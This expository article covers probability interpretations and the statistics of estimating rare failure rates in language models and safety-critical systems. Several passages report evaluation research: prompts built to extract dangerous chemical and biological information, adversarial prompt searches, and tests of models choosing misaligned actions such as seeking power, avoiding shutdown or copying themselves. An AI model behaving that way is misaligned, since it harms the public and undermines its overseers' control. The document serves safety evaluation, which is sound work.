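Gillies's long run is finite, so it is closer to what testers can observe than von Mises's infinite sequence. The frequency in that run also has to match the probability only approximately.

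Critics mainly complain that propensities are obscure. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock objects that calling the property a propensity "does little to indicate just what this property is". Critics compare this to the explanation given by the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Gillies himself rejects single-case propensities as untestable. Defenders such as Ronald Giere compare propensities to electric charge, which physicists also know by its effects. Hitchcock replies that experiments revealed the general properties of charge, such as that like charges repel, but that no experiment could show that propensities add up as probabilities do.

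### Humphreys's paradox

Paul Humphreys raised a more technical problem in 1985 and defended it against several replies in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*. We can give the probability of an earlier event given a later one, though a later event apparently can't have a tendency to produce an earlier one. A person exposed to influenza has some tendency to catch it, but it is odd to say that a person with influenza has a tendency to have been exposed last week.

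A few assumptions turn the oddity into a contradiction. Humphreys used the example of a photon that may hit a half-silvered mirror and then pass through it, but the same argument works with a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-1,000 propensity to begin an answer with a misleading phrase. If it begins that way, it has a one-in-1,000 propensity to fail, and otherwise it never fails. Its overall failure rate is one in a million.

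By Bayes' rule, the propensity to begin with the phrase, given that the answer fails, is 100%, because the chatbot can fail only if its answer begins with the phrase. But the beginning comes before the failure, so if later events can't alter earlier propensities, this propensity is still one in 1,000.

Christopher McCurdy and David Miller reply that the propensity belongs to the system at the start and concerns both events together. The system's design doesn't allow a failure without the phrase, so 100% is correct. Humphreys answers that this preserves the mathematics but gives up what made propensities distinctive, and he concludes that propensities aren't ordinary probabilities. Gillies disagrees, but *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* argues that his long-run version is vulnerable to a variant of the paradox.

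The paradox has little effect on claimed failure rates, because it concerns reasoning backwards, and a claimed rate runs forwards from a use to a possible failure. It does matter when someone uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that a failure came from an unreliable chatbot. That probability is better understood as a degree of confidence than as a propensity of the failure.

### How a language model draws an answer

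With a language model, engineers can say much more about what the propensity is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the mechanism step by step. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

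T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In their example, a customer-service program has four possible next steps when a customer requests a refund. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a refusal is 1.9%. If the customer is entitled to the refund and a refusal counts as a failure, this is the failure probability for that step. It falls to about 0.08% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at 2. The same model with the same prompt can fail about a hundred times as often at the higher temperature as at the lower one, which supports Popper's choice to attribute propensities to the whole set-up.

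The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For a fixed prompt x,

f(x) = sum of P(answer | x) over all failing answers

Researchers could in principle compute f(x), the chance that the model fails on prompt x, from the model itself once someone has decided which answers count as failures. There are far too many possible answers to sum their probabilities directly, so researchers have to estimate f(x).

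The formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If a failing answer exists at all, a model that samples from the full list has some chance of producing it, so "this model never fails" is false before anyone has seen a failure. (Rounding can turn the smallest probabilities into zero, and many operators exclude unlikely tokens from the draw, which can make some failures impossible.)

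This largely answers the complaint about obscurity, at least for one fixed prompt, because the tendency to fail consists of the model's scores and the procedure for drawing tokens. The reference class is also much less arbitrary, because every answer to the same prompt at the same settings comes from the same probabilities.

### Whether a pseudo-random draw is chance

Computers usually make these draws with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a series of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The numbers look random, but the same seed always gives the same series. Hydari and Iqbal describe the model's answer as a sample from a distribution before the seed is fixed and a deterministic function of its inputs afterwards.

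Once the seed is fixed, the answer is certain either to fail or to succeed. The philosopher David Lewis held that chances strictly between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism, so by that standard the chatbot's failure wasn't a matter of chance. Barry Loewer agrees that determinism rules out such chances if they are understood as propensities, but he argues that a deterministic theory can still contain real chances if it includes probabilities for the starting conditions, as the physics of gases does. On Loewer's view, the chance of failure could come from how the operator picks the seeds.

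Von Mises's definition is also too strict for draws from a single seed. The logician Alonzo Church made the definition precise by allowing any selection rule that a computer could follow. A computer can reproduce the pseudo-random series, so it could pick out in advance only the draws that will fail on a given prompt. The series therefore isn't a collective, although nobody without the seed would notice. Gillies's long-run theory fits better, because "answer this prompt with a new seed" is a repeatable condition and a good generator produces stable frequencies.

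Whether each trial uses a new random draw matters more for testing a claimed failure rate than the philosophical question does. If an engineer replays a failure 1,000 times with the same seed and otherwise identical conditions, all 1,000 runs will fail, but together they count as one trial.

### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead take the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. Nothing is drawn at random, so f(x) should be either 0 or 1 for each prompt. An overall rate of one in a million would then mean that one use in a million involves a prompt on which the model always fails.

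In practice, the answers still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reports giving a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

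The cause is how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a program that starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts first. Servers process many users' messages together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. When Thinking Machines Lab used the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The method slowed its test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that the software used by companies to run models has begun to include such methods.

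Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The model's top choice of token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and in every case the two best tokens had almost equal scores. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 all gave the same statistics. They conclude that the variation comes from the arithmetic being done in one of a few possible orders, not from random noise.

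Small changes like these can add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of complete answers differed in at least one token between the two ways of running the model. Answers that differ can both be correct, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are.

Suppose, though, that "New York City" had been a mistake. Its frequency was 0.8% in that test, but on a server with different traffic it might have been 0% or 100%. "Temperature zero" therefore does not fully describe the set-up, and a claimed failure rate also depends on the mix of server loads. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same arithmetic shifts the token probabilities, so it may matter at higher temperatures too.

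A low failure rate at temperature zero is also weak evidence about sampled answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one greedy answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each.

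### Which prompt arrives and which answer is drawn

Angell and colleagues distinguish two sources of variation in a model's failures: the prompts that people send and the answers that the model gives to each one. Let w(x) be the share of uses in which prompt x arrives. The overall failure rate is then

F = sum of w(x) × f(x) over all prompts x

Here a prompt means everything the model receives, including hidden instructions and earlier messages. The failure probability f(x) depends on the model and its settings, while the share w(x) depends on the users and can't be determined by inspecting the model. An overall failure rate depends on both, so it can change when people start sending different prompts.

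Very different patterns of failure can give the same overall rate. In each row below, F is one in a million. The last column gives the chance that a user who has just seen a failure will see another after sending the same prompt again, with a new draw:

| Pattern | Chance of a second failure |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails once in a million draws | one in a million |
| One use in 1,000 involves a prompt that fails once in 1,000 draws | one in 1,000 |
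| One use in a million involves a prompt that always fails | 100% |

In general, the chance is the sum of w(x) × f(x)² divided by the sum of w(x) × f(x). A user in the first row got an unlucky draw, while a user in the last row had no bad luck with the draw but had asked an unusual question. Both could truthfully report a failure by a chatbot that fails once in a million uses.

Many disputes about a reported failure are about which of these quantities is meant. "The model never fails on this prompt" means that f(x) is zero, and one genuine failure refutes it. A failure that recurs on new draws meets Popper's demand for reproducibility, but only for that prompt, and it does not determine F. A prompt on which the model fails half the time would push F above one in a million by itself only if it made up more than two in a million of all uses. At ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, that would be more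 than 5,000 messages a day.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a failure because it doesn't recur. Suppose the company sends the user's prompt 1,000 times and gets 1,000 good answers. By the rule of three, this supports only the claim that f(x) is at most about three in 1,000. The user's screenshot may still be genuine, since a failure probability of one in 10,000 would be consistent with these results. The company may also have unknowingly sent a different prompt, if the earlier messages or hidden instructions differed from the user's.

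Even a small change of wording can change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models into answering. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully about once in a million times. For one rewording of it, they estimated 19%, about 200,000 times as high. A company that tested only the original wording could correctly report a rate of one in a million for that prompt, and a user who reworded the request could still get a harmful answer on the first try.

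## Estimating rare failure rates in language models

If a chatbot has no failures in a test of 3,000 prompts, the rule of three supports only an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on its failure rate. A billion uses could still produce 1,000 failures or 100,000.

Larger tests would help, but they take a lot of computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that measuring a probability of about one in 100,000 may take around a million samples, almost all of them ordinary answers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test.

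### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues start with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. If the behaviour is a failure, this is the f(x) of the previous section. A tester who tries two prompts once each may get a safe answer to both, even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a billion and one in 50.

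The more prompts a tester tries, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them tends to be. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. Then, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants. To estimate them, the researchers turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it. Extending the line gives a forecast for more prompts than they tested.

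For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase:

| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | one in 10,000 (measured) |
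| 10,000 | one in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | one in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 million | one in 15 (forecast) |

Averaged over all prompts, this gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. About 90% of that comes from prompts riskier than any that a test of 1,000 would usually contain. The forecast is sensitive to the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt in the test. If that were one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the overall rate would be about 0.3 in a million, and a claim of "at most one in a million" would look true instead of false.

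Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the information. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured each prompt's probability of eliciting one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because a program can calculate that without sampling any answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

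The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a false safety claim look true.

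A model can reveal the same information in many sentences, so the probability of any one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The second kind of behaviour was choosing a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question, such as seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the hidden instructions that told the model what job it was doing. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned action more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most.

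None of these forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. The researchers think the method could extend to billions of prompts, because the line would extend only a little further on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the method also assumes the test includes every kind of task that will appear in use. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a kind on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of them, so the line would describe only the other prompts. The true failure rate would be at least one in 100,000, even if the forecast were lower.

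### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues worked on a narrower problem, estimating f(x) for one prompt at a time. They used importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events, which works like this for a language model:

1. Make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often.
2. Send the prompt to the altered copy k times and have a judge, usually another language model, label each answer as harmful or not.
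3. For each harmful answer, calculate how probable that exact answer is from the original model and from the altered copy, and divide the first number by the second.
4. Add up these ratios and divide by k.

If P is the probability from the original model and Q the probability from the altered copy, then

estimate of f(x) = (1/k) × sum of P(answer | x) / Q(answer | x) over the harmful answers

Suppose the altered copy gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as probable from the copy as from the original. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

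Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. The method also worked for estimating how often a model invents facts or agrees with users to please them.

If the altered copy cannot produce some of the harmful answers that the original can, those answers never appear in the sample and the estimate is too low. The researchers dealt with this by mixing the original model's probabilities into the copy's, or by having the original finish answers that the copy had started. When the copy differs too much from the original, most of its harmful answers are ones the original would almost never give, so a few samples carry nearly all the weight and the estimate varies widely between runs.

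The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and left out prompts whose samples contained no harmful answer. This check works well for probabilities around one in 1,000, but not for the smallest figures they report. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by counting samples.

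Some methods return an estimate of exactly zero when they fail to find a rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes this problem in a version of importance sampling that searches over prompts instead of answers. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper recommends choosing between methods according to which error would do more harm. For someone checking an upper bound on a failure rate, a mistaken zero is especially bad because it looks like the best possible result.

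Importance sampling also requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which most companies keep private. Liu and colleagues avoid the altered copy but still need to see inside the model. They have the original model start many answers at once and pause it at intervals. At each pause, they duplicate unfinished answers that seem likely to fail, drop some of the others, and adjust how much each one counts so that the total stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if they guess poorly which answers will fail, though poor guesses make it less precise.

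### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues introduced RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's answers, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026). They studied two failures that waste computing power: very long answers and endless repetition. A program can measure both without a judge.

For one test, they sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompts generated at random from a fixed distribution and looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens. Among the first 1,000 prompts, the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. The researchers kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new answer also had at least 878 tokens. In the resulting group of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens. They repeated the process, and the next cut-off was 8,118 tokens. In the last group,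 about a third of the answers reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one answer that long, which is far too few to measure the probability well.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with public weights, along with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the same set of random prompts, the ten public models' chances of answering with at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. GPT-5.4's chance was 1.3%, and in nearly all of its longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance before the model wrote anything to the user.

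The prompts behind these figures are unlike anything people type into a chatbot. Eshra and colleagues generate each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and using a second language model's vocabulary to convert them into 40 tokens, which need not form a sentence. The choice of second model can greatly change the result. GPT-OSS-20B's chance of a very long answer was 1.8% with one and 30.5% with another. The researchers therefore say that their figures are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

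The three methods differ in what they vary and what they require:

| | Jones and colleagues | Angell and colleagues | Eshra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The prompt | The answer to a fixed prompt | The prompt |
| How they reach rare failures | Extend a line from the riskiest prompts | Reweight answers from an altered copy | Multiply the probabilities of several stages |
| Access needed | Token probabilities, or many answers to each prompt | The model's weights | Answers only |
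| How they identify a failure | Usually a fixed sentence, keyword or choice | A judge model | Length or repetition |

RareTrap continues until it reaches the failure itself, so it doesn't rely on extending a line. But Eshra and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling in only four cases. All their estimates are far above one in a million, and they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures. Ties can also bias the result, for instance when many answers have the same length.

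### Failures found by searching

Companies often hire people or use programs to search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Suppose a program tries 5,000 versions of a prompt, improving each on the last, and the final version produces a harmful answer. Reporting this as one failure in 5,000 would be wrong, because the program chose each version based on earlier ones that looked promising, and ordinary users might never have sent any of them.

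How much this failure adds to the overall rate depends on how often people send that prompt, and the search doesn't reveal this.

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that it can miss failures because it looks at the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck on prompts that are only slightly better than similar prompts.

Williams and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with a collection of real prompts that had made OpenAI's earlier models misbehave. They looked at types of disallowed content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Results on the collected prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

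Testers can still concentrate on risky cases and get a valid estimate of the failure rate, as long as they know how likely each case was to enter the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. A program scores posts for risk. Pinterest samples high-scoring posts more often and gives each of them less weight in the total.

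The same correction works for a chatbot. Suppose 1% of its messages are of a risky kind, and a tester draws 5,000 messages from that 1% and 5,000 from the rest. If ten of the risky messages lead to failures and none of the others do, the uncorrected rate is one in 1,000. The corrected estimate is 1% of 10/5,000, or one in 50,000. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in their replayed conversations. A search that keeps changing its prompts until one causes a failure usually provides no sampling probabilities, so nobody can correct its results this way.

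### Rejecting a claim before anyone sees a failure

These methods can also provide evidence against a claimed failure rate before any user has seen a failure. Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and estimate by importance sampling that the model fails on each of them about once in 50,000 answers. The overall failure rate would then be about 20 in a million, so a claim of "at most one in a million" looks false. If the testers had instead collected one answer to each prompt, they would have had a 98% chance of seeing no failures and no reason to doubt the claim.

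This works best when the risk is spread evenly over many prompts. If most of the risk comes from one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss those prompts, and the testers have to rely on a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Rejecting the claim would then depend partly on an assumption about prompts they have never seen. The forecast may be reason enough to delay a release, but it is weaker evidence than measuring more failures than the claimed rate predicts.

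Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability while people are using a model. If it rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the company has a warning even if every answer so far has been harmless.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of these estimates depend on a program that decides which answers are failures. Let F be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and e the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Then

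measured rate = s × F + e × (1 − F)

F = (measured rate − e) / (s − e)

When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of cases. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the cases without a violation, about half of the cases it flags are false alarms. For a chatbot that fails once in a million uses, the same judge would flag about 1,000 good answers for every real failure.

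The second formula corrects for this in principle, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to attach a confidence interval to the result. But the correction requires an accurate value of e. To measure a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of one in a million, people would have to check about a billion good answers by hand. It is much easier to check the 1,000 or so answers the judge flags in each million.

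Importance sampling makes false alarms more damaging. In the earlier example, the altered copy gave 250 harmful answers and 250 harmless ones. On average, the original model is about twice as likely as the copy to give a particular harmless answer, so each false alarm typically counts as about two failures. One false alarm among the 500 answers would add about 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, about 40 times the true probability of one in 10,000.

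Checking the flagged answers doesn't help with failures that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a company's AI agents. It concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without separate human checks. This is right if the judge might never detect the failure in question. If checks show that it catches a fifth of such failures, the rule of three still gives a limit, but a weaker one. Supporting "at most one in a million" with 95% confidence would take 15 million uses without a flagged failure, instead of 3 million.

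## When the conditions of use change

Even an accurately measured failure rate applies only to the kind of use in which it was measured. In engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives, including the share of each kind. A distribution shift is a change in that mix between the trials behind a claim and the uses to which people apply the claim. Such a shift can change the failure rate even if the system stays the same.

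Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is hard, and a chatbot fails on 1% of hard prompts and never on the others. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. If hard prompts later make up one in 100, the overall rate rises to one in 10,000, even though the chatbot answers each prompt as well as before.

### One failure after a shift

Suppose the company correctly measured a failure rate of one in a million in spring, hard prompts became common over the summer, and a new customer sees a failure within 1,000 uses in autumn. At the spring rate, the chance of that was 0.1%, so the customer has good reason to reject one in a million as the autumn rate. The company's claim is still true of spring. The autumn prompts made the failure about 95 times as probable, but it would have been just as probable if the rate had been that high from the start, so the customer can't tell from the failure alone whether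 the rate rose or the company's figure was always wrong.

Counting the hard prompts can help to show whether the conditions of use have changed. A sample of 1,000 messages would contain 0.1 hard prompts on average in spring and ten in autumn. An engineer who can recognise hard prompts could therefore detect the shift from that sample, even though the chatbot would probably answer all 1,000 messages correctly.

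A clean record from before the shift may also be weak evidence about the uses that matter now. A million failure-free uses in spring would have included only about 100 hard prompts, and the other successes aren't evidence about hard prompts. A chatbot that fails on 1% of hard prompts has a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its guidance software was used under new conditions. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster. A number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts the probability that this control system would destroy the rocket at 100%.

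A language model's conditions of use include the tools it can call as well as the prompts it receives. Williams and colleagues separated the two when they examined their forecasts for GPT-5.4. Using conversations from the previous model's users would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. The largest errors, including the 21-fold one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulated service and the real one.

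### Reweighting old results

If the chatbot's failure probability on each kind of prompt hasn't changed, engineers can correct the old results for the new mix:

new rate = sum of (new share / old share) × old share × failure probability, over all kinds of prompt

One can estimate the new failure rate by weighting each old trial by how much more or less common its kind has become. Suppose the spring record has ten failures, all on hard prompts, in ten million uses, and hard prompts are now 100 times as common. Each failure then counts as 100, so the estimate becomes 1,000 in ten million, or one in 10,000.

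This works only if the hard prompts in autumn are similar to those in spring. If they were mostly long sums in spring and are mostly legal questions in autumn, the chatbot's failure rate on them may no longer be 1%, and the engineers need finer categories.

Sometimes engineers know how the mix has changed but not which kinds of prompt caused the old failures. They can still use the largest factor by which any kind has become more common, S:

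new rate ≤ S × old rate

No old failure can count for more than S, so the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of S. In the example S is 100, and the rate rises by the full factor of 100 because every failure comes from the kind of prompt that grew most. S is never below 1, because when one kind of prompt becomes less common, another must become more common, so this bound can't show that the rate has improved.

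*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) covers the case where testing produced no failures. N failure-free tests count as only N/S tests under the new conditions. If S is 100, a million failure-free uses in spring count as 10,000 in autumn, and they support an upper bound of three failures in 10,000 uses instead of three in a million.

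Their own example is a protection system that passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of emergency. If the tests match real use, the 95% upper bound is about one failure in 1,000. But only six of the tests cover the rarest kind. If its share of real emergencies turns out to be 10.2% instead of 0.2%, S is 51 and the simple bound rises to 5.1%. (An exact calculation gives 4.0%.)

The remedy is to test rare kinds more than their expected share requires. With 300 extra tests of the rarest kind, a rise of ten percentage points in any one kind's share would only slightly more than double the bound. With 300 extra tests of every kind, the bound wouldn't rise at all.

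This kind of bound doesn't help with untested inputs, because their old share is zero and dividing by it makes S infinite. Suppose the company starts letting users upload photographs, and 2% of messages include one. The old record doesn't rule out a failure on every message with a photograph, so the overall failure rate could be 2% or slightly more, even if millions of text messages were handled correctly.

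Companies can also keep measuring the mix of inputs after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recalculates the risk whenever this mix, called the operational profile, changes. For a kind of input with t clean tests, it estimates the failure probability as 1/(t + 2) and multiplies this by that kind's current share of inputs. After 100 clean tests, hard prompts would contribute about one in a million to the overall estimate in spring and one in 10,000 in autumn. One strategy is to keep testing until the risk returns to its old level, which would take about 10,000 more clean tests of hard prompts. A chatbot that fails on 1% of hard prompts would fail about 100 times in that many tests, so the company would discover the problem.

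When engineers can't calculate such factors, they may still have good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either counting all the old evidence or throwing it all away. They consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving, where the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. Their assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer. In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the car is at least as safe in summer.

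### Dependent trials and coarse records

Trials under shared conditions may not be independent. Salako and Zhao give several reasons why failures cluster. A program's inputs can drift into a region it handles badly and stay there for a while, or a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state. The surroundings can also become more demanding, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather. Long runs of successes can likewise occur if the inputs stay in a region the program handles well.

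A small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken a claim of a low failure rate. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that failures tend to follow failures, the bound rises to one in ten, about 2,000 times as high.

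The worst case is again a system that either works throughout the test or fails throughout it. If its failure rate is one in ten, such a system has a 90% chance of completing the test without a failure.

Salako and Zhao found that doubt about whether tests are independent is much less damaging when the software might be completely free of faults. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, a companion paper from 2022, shows that assessors can include this doubt in the calculation instead of assuming independence.

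Records can also be misleading if they omit the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car make a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. The study uses conservative Bayesian inference, so its results are worst cases.

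Knowing the kind of mistake makes no difference if the monitor never makes one. But suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who doesn't needs about a thousandth as many. The second assessor has less information and is trying to be cautious, yet reaches a far more optimistic conclusion.

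A good monitor might make one kind of mistake fairly often and another hardly ever. A mistake of the second kind is strong evidence against the monitor being good, but an assessor whose record doesn't distinguish the two kinds can't take that into account. If the assessor's beliefs leave open the possibility that a good monitor can never make the second kind, a mistake reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no further success restores it.

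Salako and Muhammad cite a similar finding by Peter Popov. An assessment that ignored a car's different modes of operation was sometimes more optimistic than one that included them, even though it used a method meant to be conservative. A company that records only the total numbers of uses and failures may therefore be unable to tell how much a failure should worry it.

### Growing a deployment in stages

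*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem for developers of driverless cars. Only large-scale use can show with confidence that a car is safe enough, but developers need some confidence in its safety before they can justify large-scale use. The usual solution is to start small and expand while things go well. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and worked out how fast use can expand.

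As in the earlier example of aircraft software, c is the initial probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and q is its failure probability per use if it does have one. After n uses without a failure,

P(no failure in the next m uses) = [c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)^(n + m)] / [c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so the method takes the value that gives the lowest answer. The result then depends only on c and on how large m is compared with n. For 95% confidence that the next stage will be free of failures, these are the limits:

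| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further use, as a multiple of past use | Further time if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| just under 95% | 100 | 9 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence can allow three times as much further use as the system has already had, so each successful stage quadruples the total. Ten stages would take a system from 1,000 uses to about a billion. The last row shows that predictions much further ahead than this depend almost entirely on the initial confidence.

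Under this method, one failure ends the process because it proves that the system has a fault. The paper calls this reasonable early on. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, one in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But even a car that meets the target will eventually have an accident, so the method no longer works later on.

It is also hard to believe that a chatbot or driverless car has no faults at all, so one proposal is to replace "no dangerous faults" with "a failure rate below some very low limit". The formula is then approximately right as long as a system at that limit would be very unlikely to fail during the period considered.

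The conditions in each stage must also resemble those in the next. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test car can't sample every region where the future fleet will drive. A chatbot company has the same problem if it starts with its own staff. Suppose one staff prompt in 10,000 is hard, but one public prompt in 100 is. Then 100,000 staff uses without a failure provide only as much evidence as 1,000 such public uses, because each set includes about 10 hard prompts. The company should therefore allow about 3,000 public uses in the next stage, not 300,000.

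### Updates to the system

An update changes the system rather than its inputs, so the old trials may no longer count. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use have not changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest this may be too strict. Small changes can make a system much less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less than it was before the change.

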